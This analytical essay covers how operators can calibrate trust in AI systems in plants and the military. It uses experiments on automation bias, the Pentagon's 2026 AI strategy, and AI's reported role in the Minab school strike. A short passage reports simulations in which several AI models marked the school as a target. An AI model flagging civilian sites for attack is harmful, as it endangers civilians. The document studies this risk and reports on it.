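Rules on testing and updates determine which system an operator works with. She still has to decide, one case at a time, whether to accept its output. To decide well, she needs:

1. the operating domain, in terms she can check
2. a signal when the present case lies outside it
3. confidence figures that match the system's actual accuracy
4. notice of what each update changed
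5. practice that includes failures
6. time and authority to refuse
7. the skill to take over

Applying the experiments below to plant operators is partly guesswork, because most of them tested members of the public or military cadets and none took place in a working nuclear or chemical control room. The learned controller at Yokkaichi provides some experience from a real plant, but Yokogawa's accounts don't compare operators who received different information or training.

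### The operating domain and a warning outside it

Developers may define an operating domain statistically, for instance as all inputs that resemble the training data, but an operator can't check that from her desk. For the refinery's alarm model, they might instead tell her that engineers tested it during steady running on two named feedstocks, but not during start-up or with more than five sensors out of service. She can see whether each of these conditions applies. Each limit should also come with an action, such as ignoring the model's labels until start-up is over.

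A written domain covers only the conditions that engineers thought of, so an automatic signal also helps. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a skin-cancer classifier that gives each image a reliability score from 0 to 100. The software compares how the network processes the new image with how it processed similar training images, and a low score means that the image is unlike the training data. In one example the classifier scored a lesion 98 out of 100 for melanoma, but the reliability score was only 11. A warning like that would have been useful in the Air Force targeting test, where the program still reported high confidence on images from an unfamiliar angle.

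These signals are sometimes wrong too. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 alarms at the refinery fall outside the domain, and the signal catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would produce 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, and two unfamiliar alarms would pass without a warning. That is tolerable if the operator only has to spend four minutes checking each warning, but if each warning shuts down a unit, she will soon want to switch the signal off.

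### Confidence that matches accuracy

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 cases it marks as 90% sure, about 90 should be right. Calibrated trust is a property of the person using the system, and overconfident scores make it much harder to achieve.

Suppose the alarm model attaches one of three confidence figures to each label:

| Confidence shown | Alarms | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
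|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 570 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 240 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Engineers often summarise the mismatch as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. Here the gaps are 4, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 5.4 points.

The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy does the most harm at the highest scores. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes and a wrong label loses the refinery 500 minutes of production on average, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10/500, or 2%. An operator who believes the scores will therefore accept every label marked 99% without checking. Among 600 such labels, she expects six errors but lets 30 through. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with results on fresh cases and rescaling them, so that 99% becomes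 95%. This doesn't make the model more accurate, but the operator will know to check those labels.

Calibration is not enough by itself. A model that is right 87% of the time and marks every alarm "87%" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which alarms to check. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular equipment, since alarms marked 90% might be right 95% of the time on pumps and 70% on compressors. Engineers therefore need to check calibration for each important class of case, and again after every update. Operators can't do this from experience, because if the true figure is 90%, chance alone could easily produce anything from 84 to 96 correct alarms in 100.

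An operator also needs some idea of her own accuracy. If the model is 80% sure that a compressor alarm is spurious, an engineer who judges such alarms correctly 95% of the time should usually trust her own judgement, while a trainee who is right 60% of the time should usually accept the model's. Ventura and colleagues cite recent work that makes this comparison for each case instead of relying on the machine's confidence alone.

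### Whether explanations and stated limitations help

Many systems also display an explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result. According to the research that Ventura and colleagues review, explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions. The accuracy people observe often affects their trust and reliance more than the displayed accuracy or confidence figures.

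Ventura and colleagues tested whether a better introduction to a system would help. In October 2025, 418 people in Britain judged 15 predictions by the skin-cancer classifier. For each prediction, they saw the melanoma score, the reliability score and a heat map, then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how likely it was to be accurate. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

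Examples alone made no clear difference. The warning about limitations changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but not their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. For individual predictions, the warning's effect on calibration depended on which measure of accuracy was the benchmark. Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

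Participants never found out which predictions were right, so it isn't surprising that they didn't improve. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, because participants only rated the predictions and didn't have to act on them.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Which of five sets of cases a participant received explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. However, some of the effect of the cases comes from how the match is calculated. Someone who rates her trust in every prediction at 70% is 10 points off if the classifier is right 80% of the time and 20 points off if it is right half the time, even if she has noticed no difference. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

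Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates how far a user's trust exceeds the system's trustworthiness and intervenes. They designed it to respond to overtrust with explanations, but in 15 sessions, corrections to the chatbot's output narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred. Six cases are very few, and a correction may narrow the gap by raising the estimate of the system's trustworthiness instead of lowering the user's trust.

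A stated limitation seems most useful when the operator can act on it. A weld inspector who reads that "blurred images can reverse the result" knows to check the sharpness of the X-ray before she accepts the model's label, whereas "this model can make mistakes" applies equally to every case.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people use advice on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their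 answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience, and found that whether people changed their answer after AI advice depended on it. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, people with a little background are prone to automation bias, while those with none tend to be averse to algorithms.

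These rates don't establish that by themselves, because changing an answer can be right or wrong. The people with the most background in AI, whose reliance Horowitz and Kahn consider the most appropriate, changed their answers even less often than the supposedly averse beginners. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Of the changes that affected accuracy after algorithmic advice, about half were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

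The participants also did little better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when chance would have produced 2.5. The advice was wrong about half the time, however well tested the adviser was said to be. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an untrained operator with an unfamiliar machine, but we can learn less from it about a trained operator.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

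| Measure | Young public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| General trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still undergoing tests | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets expressed about as much trust in AI as the public but were less than half as likely to follow its wrong advice. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this difference. The difference remains after allowing for practice scores, as the last row shows. Skill could still help explain it, because someone who can identify the aircraft can see that the advice is wrong, and five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

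The cadets also took more notice of how well tested the adviser was said to be. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibration, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. An army that describes a system as extensively tested should expect its officers to rely on it more, so it should make sure the description is true.

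Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals are about as large as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The totals therefore probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right. A participant who kept her correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected good advice.

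The comparison can't show whether West Point's training made the difference. AI became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The task also measured only errors of commission, so it couldn't show whether cadets would notice an enemy aircraft that the AI had failed to report.

### What officers and medics will delegate

Surveys of military personnel mostly measure which systems they say they would trust. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) reports a survey of cadets. According to Kahn and colleagues, military respondents in such studies trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

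*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this conjoint experiment, officers judged hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis. The systems' features varied at random, which let researchers estimate the effect of each one. The officers preferred non-lethal, precise systems under some human control, which matches the findings in Lushenko's 2024 commentary. They also trusted AI more when there was international oversight, and weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

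These preferences are reasonable, but an officer can't use international oversight to judge whether today's recommendation is right. The systems officers say they trust may also differ from the ones they would use. Lushenko (2023) argues in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they don't trust. Operators therefore can't assume that a commander who approves a system trusts it.

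A trial with medics came closer to an actual decision to delegate. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran it in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton, using methods from a DARPA programme. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants decided which casualties to treat first in desktop and later virtual-reality scenarios that had no correct answer. For example, they might have to choose between an injured attacker and a victim, or decide whether to favour someone from a similar military background. The researchers then showed them decisions by an AI that either matched their priorities or did not, and asked whether they would delegate to this "medic". Participants learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

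The announcement doesn't give any results or the number of participants. If the trial finds that medics delegate more to an AI that shares their priorities, this might be sound, because they can predict its choices. But an AI with the same priorities can still misjudge how badly someone is bleeding. It could also copy a medic's bias towards her own side, which she would be unlikely to notice because she shares it. Participants didn't know they were judging an AI, so the trial can't show how that knowledge would affect them.

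### Notice of updates and practice with failures

After an update, operators need to know which of their habits are now wrong. The refinery's retrained model has errors only with compressors, so the update notice should tell operators that they need to start checking compressor alarms and can stop checking the rest. A tired crew may still not read the notice or act on it. The refinery could test whether they do by including some mislabelled compressor alarms in a drill before the new version goes live.

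Drills are also the only practical way for trainees to see enough failures. If a model mislabels 2% of alarms, a trainee would need to work through about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. An instructor with a simulator can put ten errors into a session of 50 alarms and tell her afterwards which labels were wrong. In the aircraft experiments, participants learned whether their own identifications were right but never practised with the adviser, so they could not find out how bad its advice was.

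A session with a fifth of the labels wrong could teach trainees to distrust a good model, so instructors should tell them the true error rate and include some ordinary sessions. They should also include cases where the system fails to flag something. An operator who has practised only on wrong labels may learn to question what is on her screen but never look for what is missing.

### Time, authority and the skill to take over

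An operator can use her knowledge of a system only if she has time. If the refinery has 30 alarms an hour and a proper check takes four minutes, checking them all would take two hours every hour. A procedure that requires her to verify every label then makes her responsible for something she can't do. Mayer warns that people who must act quickly may not even look at a system's confidence. Managers could reduce the number of alarms that need a check, add staff, or acknowledge that operators aren't doing the checks.

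Operators' authority depends partly on what they think will happen if they use it. The operators at Yokkaichi had the means to stop the learned controller, but some telephoned first to ask whether they were allowed to. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures alone can cause overreliance if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Questionnaires about individual bias would not detect this cause.

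Refusing to rely on a system can also be dangerous. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output, according to Kahn and colleagues. Mayer describes virtual US Army experiments in which people micromanaged their drone swarms and consistently lost to AI-controlled swarms. An operator therefore needs both the authority to refuse and a sound basis for doing so, which depends partly on her own skill.

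In the aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Lee and See review similar results from laboratory studies with a simulated pasteurisation plant. People tended to take manual control when their confidence in their own ability exceeded their trust in the automation, which helps only if that confidence is justified.

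Reliable automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. Mayer cites the journalist William Langewiesche's account of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. A faulty airspeed reading confused pilots who were used to automated aids, and they failed to make fairly simple corrections that might have saved the aircraft. The plant at Yokkaichi could eventually have a similar problem, because operators who joined after the learned controller took over may rarely have adjusted the valves by hand. Regular shifts without the controller would maintain this skill, though the plant would use somewhat more steam.

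### How the needs differ between tasks

Mayer divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous platforms and decision support. In data analysis, software combines sensor readings, translates messages or picks out targets in images. The operator may not realise that AI has shaped what she sees, so the display should show which parts were measured and which a model inferred. Calibrated confidence is especially useful here because engineers can count how often the labels are right. The operator may also be able to check another sensor.

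People near an autonomous platform, such as a robot that moves with an infantry squad, need to know what it is about to do. Mayer cites a study in which displaying such a robot's intentions and logic improved soldiers' awareness and understanding. This doesn't show that they relied on the robot more appropriately, but it should at least help them keep out of its way. A robot that moves predictably is easier to trust but also easier for an enemy to anticipate. A clear signal just before it moves might help the squad while revealing less to the enemy. Supervisors' awareness of the situation tends to decline as they oversee more machines.

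Decision-support systems suggest plans to commanders, and Mayer thinks misplaced trust in them could have the worst consequences. Confidence figures are less useful for these systems because nobody can fight the same battle 100 times to check whether a plan given a 90% chance of success works in 90 of them. According to research that Mayer cites, helping commanders understand the situation works better than just giving them options to choose from. Commanders need to know which assumptions a plan depends on, and to have enough time and independence to ask for a different plan.

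Industrial systems fall into much the same categories. The weld-inspection system analyses data, the learned valve controller acts by itself, and a program that recommends when to shut a refinery down for maintenance supports decisions. A single training course on "working with AI" would not suit the operators of any of these systems particularly well.

### An operator with ten seconds to decide

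If an air-defence operator has ten seconds to confirm or reject a classifier's report that an approaching drone is hostile, she can't read an explanation or look up the training data. She needs to have most of the relevant knowledge and practice before the drone appears.

| Need | Before the shift | In the ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Learn each limit and the action that goes with it | Recall one rule |
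| Signal outside it | Learn what the signal tends to miss | See one unmistakable mark |
| Calibrated confidence | Engineers check the figures and commanders set a threshold | See whether the case is above it |
| Notice of an update | Practise with the new version | None |
| Practice with failures | Rehearse at full speed | Recognise a familiar kind of error |
| Time and authority | Agree what happens if she does nothing | Refuse with one action |
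| Skill to take over | Identify drones without the classifier | Look at the sensor picture |

The battery's default when the operator does nothing may matter most. If it fires unless she objects, hesitating leaves her less time to stop it, whereas if it waits for her agreement, hesitating could let an attack through. Commanders can choose the default for each kind of threat in advance, and should probably choose differently for an attack by dozens of missiles and for a single aircraft near a civilian route.

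Her judgement may still make the results worse. Suppose the classifier is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. In ten seconds she catches 30% of its errors but also overrules 2% of its right answers. She corrects 15 errors and introduces 19, so the total rises from 50 to 54. If she still overruled 2% of the right answers, she would have to catch 38% of the errors to break even. This assumes all errors are equally bad, but a commander might accept four more errors overall if fewer of them meant shooting down a friendly aircraft.

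Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, has suggested using intensive simulation to see what decisions operators make and whether their interventions are necessary, as Military Times reported in July 2026. The simulation could measure how many errors operators catch and how many they introduce, if it runs at full speed and includes realistic failures. If operators can't improve on the classifier in ten seconds, requiring their approval provides no real protection. The army would then need to either give them more time or demand the same evidence for the classifier as for a weapon that fires without human approval.

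## Relying on the word of developers, testers and commanders

An air-defence operator with ten seconds to decide knows only what others have told her about her classifier's error rate, its weak spots and what the last update changed. Whether she should trust the machine therefore depends largely on whether she should believe the developers who built it, the testers who passed it and the commanders who ordered her to use it.

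### When someone else's verdict is good enough

Someone else's assessment of a system justifies trust in it if the assessor is competent to judge the system, independent of people who want a particular answer, and accountable for mistakes. The assessment must also cover the version in use.

Suppose one in ten updates to the refinery's alarm model has a dangerous fault. A competent tester rejects 90% of the faulty updates and passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, she passes 10 faulty ones and 855 sound ones, so an update she approves has about a 1.2% chance of being faulty. A tester who lacks the skill or time to catch more than half the faulty updates passes 50 of them along with the same 855 sound ones, which raises the chance to about 5.5%. If a tester passes everything, the chance stays at 10% and the approval is worthless. All three testers' approvals look the same to an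 operator, who would learn more from how often each tester has rejected updates.

An approval may not be independent if the tester's pay or promotion depends on giving it, or if it rests on the same evidence as other approvals. If a second tester checks the update with her own cases, and her misses are unrelated to the first tester's, an update that both pass has only about a 0.1% chance of being faulty. If two managers instead only read the first tester's report before signing, the certificate has three signatures but the chance is still 1.2%.

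Accountability gives a source a reason to be careful. It fails when nobody can trace an error to the person who vouched for the system, or when each organisation involved believes the check was someone else's job.

A verdict on a system applies only to the version that was tested. This condition is the easiest to break with a learning system, since the certificate may describe the March model when the April model is running. People also leave out conditions when they pass a verdict on. For example, an engineer may report that the model works in steady running on two feedstocks, but the night shift hears only that engineering has tested it.

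### RUSI's five points of trust

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the term "transitive trust" for trust in a machine that comes from trust in people. In its example, the French Army's parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes. The army helped restore that confidence by insisting that the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed.

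One jump is almost worthless as a test of the machine, because a machine that packs one parachute in 20 badly would pass 95% of the time. But the supervisor knows the machine better than the soldiers do, he can't choose a parachute that he has checked with special care, and he would be the first to suffer from a mistake. A similar arrangement is hard to make for a targeting system, whose mistakes kill people far from the developer.

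According to Balis and O'Neill, the AI tools that British forces use to support decisions enjoy high confidence partly because they are simple and their few users know the developers. They expect this kind of trust to fade as such tools spread and become harder to understand. They divide the trust that military AI needs into five "trust points":

- deployment, the purpose for which forces use AI
- data, the information that goes in
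- process, how the system and the people around it handle that information
- output, what comes out
- the organisational ecosystem, meaning the command structures, culture and division of authority in which people use it

Balis and O'Neill treat trust at these five points as multiplicative, so no trust at one point means no trust overall. A score of 0.9 at every point would give only 0.59 in total. The multiplication rule is a useful warning, but it conflicts with their suggestion that rigorous testing might be enough to deploy a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. In that case, strong evidence about output would make up for weak trust in the process.

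They call the organisational ecosystem, which includes the commander but extends beyond command, the most difficult point and arguably the most critical. A traditional headquarters passes information up through layers of staff to one person at the top. AI can give that person far more detail about the front line, which tempts senior officers to take control of small decisions. It can also give junior officers information that only their superiors used to have, so someone must decide who may act on that information. An AI system may also fail in a field that its supervisor knows little about, so another part of the organisation must be responsible for catching the error.

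The evidence for this ranking comes mostly from interviews and a few trials. A British joint headquarters tried organising its staff around four functions and then went back to the traditional branches. In a 2021 exercise with AI tools, those branches proved a poor fit, and the headquarters had to reorganise partway through. This shows that the structure was hard to change, but not that it was harder to get right than the data.

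Culture matters because a sound assessment is useless to a commander who won't accept it. Balis and O'Neill note that some commanders who dislike a piece of intelligence ask for more until it supports what they already thought. They also recommend that forces share positive stories from exercises and operations so that trust spreads faster, but this could mislead people. If 40 units try a tool, it fails in ten, and headquarters circulates only the 30 successes, the tool will appear never to have failed. Their suggestion of "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the checks that keep an aircraft airworthy throughout its life, is safer because it would keep the assessment up to date.

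### Separate duties in a plant

In a nuclear plant, these roles belong to separate organisations. The supplier builds the equipment and provides evidence that it works. The company that runs the plant is responsible for safety and decides whether the equipment is suitable. The regulator, which neither sells equipment nor runs plants, can refuse permission or order a shutdown. A control-room operator may never meet anyone from the supplier or the regulator, but she knows that several organisations would have to make a mistake before a bad model reached her.

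The separation protects her less than it seems to if all three organisations rely on the supplier's test data, as the two managers relied on the first tester's report. A regulator may also employ few people who understand machine learning. Still, a plant manager with a deadline can't overrule the regulator or halve its staff.

Armed forces combine most of these roles. A defence ministry buys a system, tests it, uses it and writes many of the rules it has to meet. Legislatures and courts provide some outside control, but usually after the event and with limited access to secret material. Much of the independent checking therefore has to be done by testers inside the ministry, who need protection from pressure from colleagues with deadlines to meet.

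### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, to speed up its use of AI. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) requires the department's AI office to agree a schedule with vendors that "enables" the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. People now call this the 30-day rule. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes it as a requirement to adopt frontier models (the most capable ones) within 30 days of release, but the memorandum does not oblige any unit to use a new model by day 30.

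The memorandum also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow fielding. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. Directive 3000.09 still applies unless someone waives it, though it probably doesn't cover a model that helps staff to plan.

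The incentives may matter as much as the waivers. Priority projects must report their deployment speed monthly. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of each AI system's use and its contribution to missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Measures of use don't distinguish calibrated trust from overtrust, because an operator who accepts every wrong answer adds as much to the total as one who accepts only right ones. A commander whose budget depends on that total is no longer an independent source when she tells her staff the system is ready.

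The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers than before. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees weapons testing, by about half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to make the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A second office, which had begun building clearer tests for AI, lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to work on site. The commentary argues that the department now relies on vendors' benchmarks.

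War on the Rocks is arguing for more money for testing, and staff numbers are only a rough guide to the quality of tests. The staff cut also came before the AI strategy, so the 30-day rule did not cause it. But the two changes compound each other, because if half as many people evaluate four times as many versions, each version gets an eighth of the effort.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep the right to limit their use in fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

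War on the Rocks reports that the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 1 May, the department increased the number of AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology.

The government reasonably argues that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a commander can't depend on a tool that a company might restrict during a war. War on the Rocks accepts much of this and calls it problematic to leave such policy decisions to private companies. It adds that the department has a weak claim to be the sole judge while the department can't properly test what it buys.

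Anthropic's limit on governments watching their own citizens is a matter of politics and law, but its limit on weapons is partly technical, and the developer knows more than the buyer about whether a model is fit to control a weapon without supervision. An Anthropic spokesman later said that today's frontier systems "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. A company that loses contracts by giving such a warning is more believable than one that publishes a flattering benchmark, though Anthropic may also gain from a reputation for caution.

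If the buyer punishes vendors for stating their systems' limits, other vendors have a reason not to disclose theirs, and operators lose one of their best sources of information about those limits. A contract could avoid this by leaving decisions about lawful use to the government, while requiring the vendor to disclose every weakness it knows of and protecting it from penalties for doing so. The government could still ignore a warning, but it couldn't claim that it hadn't received one.

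### What is known about AI in the Iran campaign

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said publicly in March 2026 that it also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to carry out the strike, according to the Arms Control Association. Central Command used the system in the war with Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the primary school in Minab, where published death counts range from just over 150 to 175.

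Reporters agree that Claude was part of Maven but disagree about what it did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. War on the Rocks writes that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) also rejected an early account of Claude's role at Central Command. These accounts are partly compatible if Claude sorted and summarised candidates that people or other software had found.

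Most of what the public knows about the school comes from unnamed officials. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of its investigation. Press accounts agree that the main error was in the target database, which still listed the school as military although a wall built between 2013 and 2016 had separated its land from a military compound. The Decoder reports that reviewers looked at the building several times without correcting the entry. It is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence before the strike.

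In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on AI among the causes of the Iran school strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a summary of that report, officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had cited sources who blamed people. Both accounts can be true, since some people kept the outdated record and others may have assumed the software would catch it.

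*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school. Nobody has shown that Claude had any part in the strike either. The evaluation company Vals later ran simulations in which several AI models marked the school as a target, but those results are not evidence of what any software did in February.

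If Bloomberg's account is right, the failure came largely from second-hand trust. The database entry was an assessment of the site before it changed. An analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 was competent and correct, but recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database. Repeated reviews added little if they all relied on the same entry. Staff relied on Maven for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform, so nobody was accountable for that check.

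Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to strike. That gives limited reassurance if the human sees only the same entry as the machine. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

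Critics of Maven can rely on outdated results too. War on the Rocks cites evaluations by an Army corps in which Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84%. Those figures date from 2024, and no newer ones are public. In March 2026, Military Times reported the 60% figure in the present tense, although it may not apply to the version used in Iran.

### Speed against slower evaluation

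Delay in fielding AI is dangerous. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret cloud. Soldiers who wait that long for a better drone detector may be killed by drones it would have found. Balis and O'Neill add that once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same.

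Supporters of speed also argue that use reveals faults that testers miss, and the response to the Minab strike gives this some support. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), and Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. Hegseth's strategy also addresses one cause of the error. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he had complained in January that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate databases, as the analyst's 2019 note was.

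The amount of testing worth waiting for depends on how quickly users would notice a fault. Suppose an army faces 100 drones a month. Its old detector misses five and a new one normally misses two, but there is a one in ten chance that the new one has a fault that makes it miss 40. Suppose also that testing always finds the fault, and that the army uses the old detector during testing and whenever it knows the new one is faulty.

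| Choice | Expected misses over six months |
|---|---|
| Deploy at once, fault shows within a week | 14.7 |
| Test for one month, then deploy | 16.5 |
| Deploy at once, fault shows after three months | 24.3 |
| Test for six months | 30 |

The six-month test is the worst choice here, which supports Hegseth's impatience. Deploying at once is best only if the fault shows quickly. A fault in a drone detector probably would, because a missed drone explodes among the people relying on the detector. A strike on a wrongly chosen target can look like a success for weeks, because the missile hits the building it was aimed at. Targeting software should therefore have longer tests than drone detectors, but the 30-day criterion is the same for both.

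Slow evaluation can also produce outdated results. If testers need six months and the vendor replaces its model every three, they always finish after the version they tested has been replaced. War on the Rocks proposes avoiding the choice between speed and thorough testing by building enough testing capacity to keep up. It argues that this would speed up adoption, because commanders field systems that have passed tests they trust, and warns that operators will bypass systems nobody has properly examined. Some surely will, but the staff in Bloomberg's account apparently relied on Maven for more than it was built to do.

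People also learn from a system's use only if they hear about its faults. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who say that officials intend to withhold the Minab report until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. Other commands that use Maven need to know now whether it warns them about old intelligence. Unless Central Command has told them privately, they can rely only on Palantir's statement and unnamed officials' accounts.
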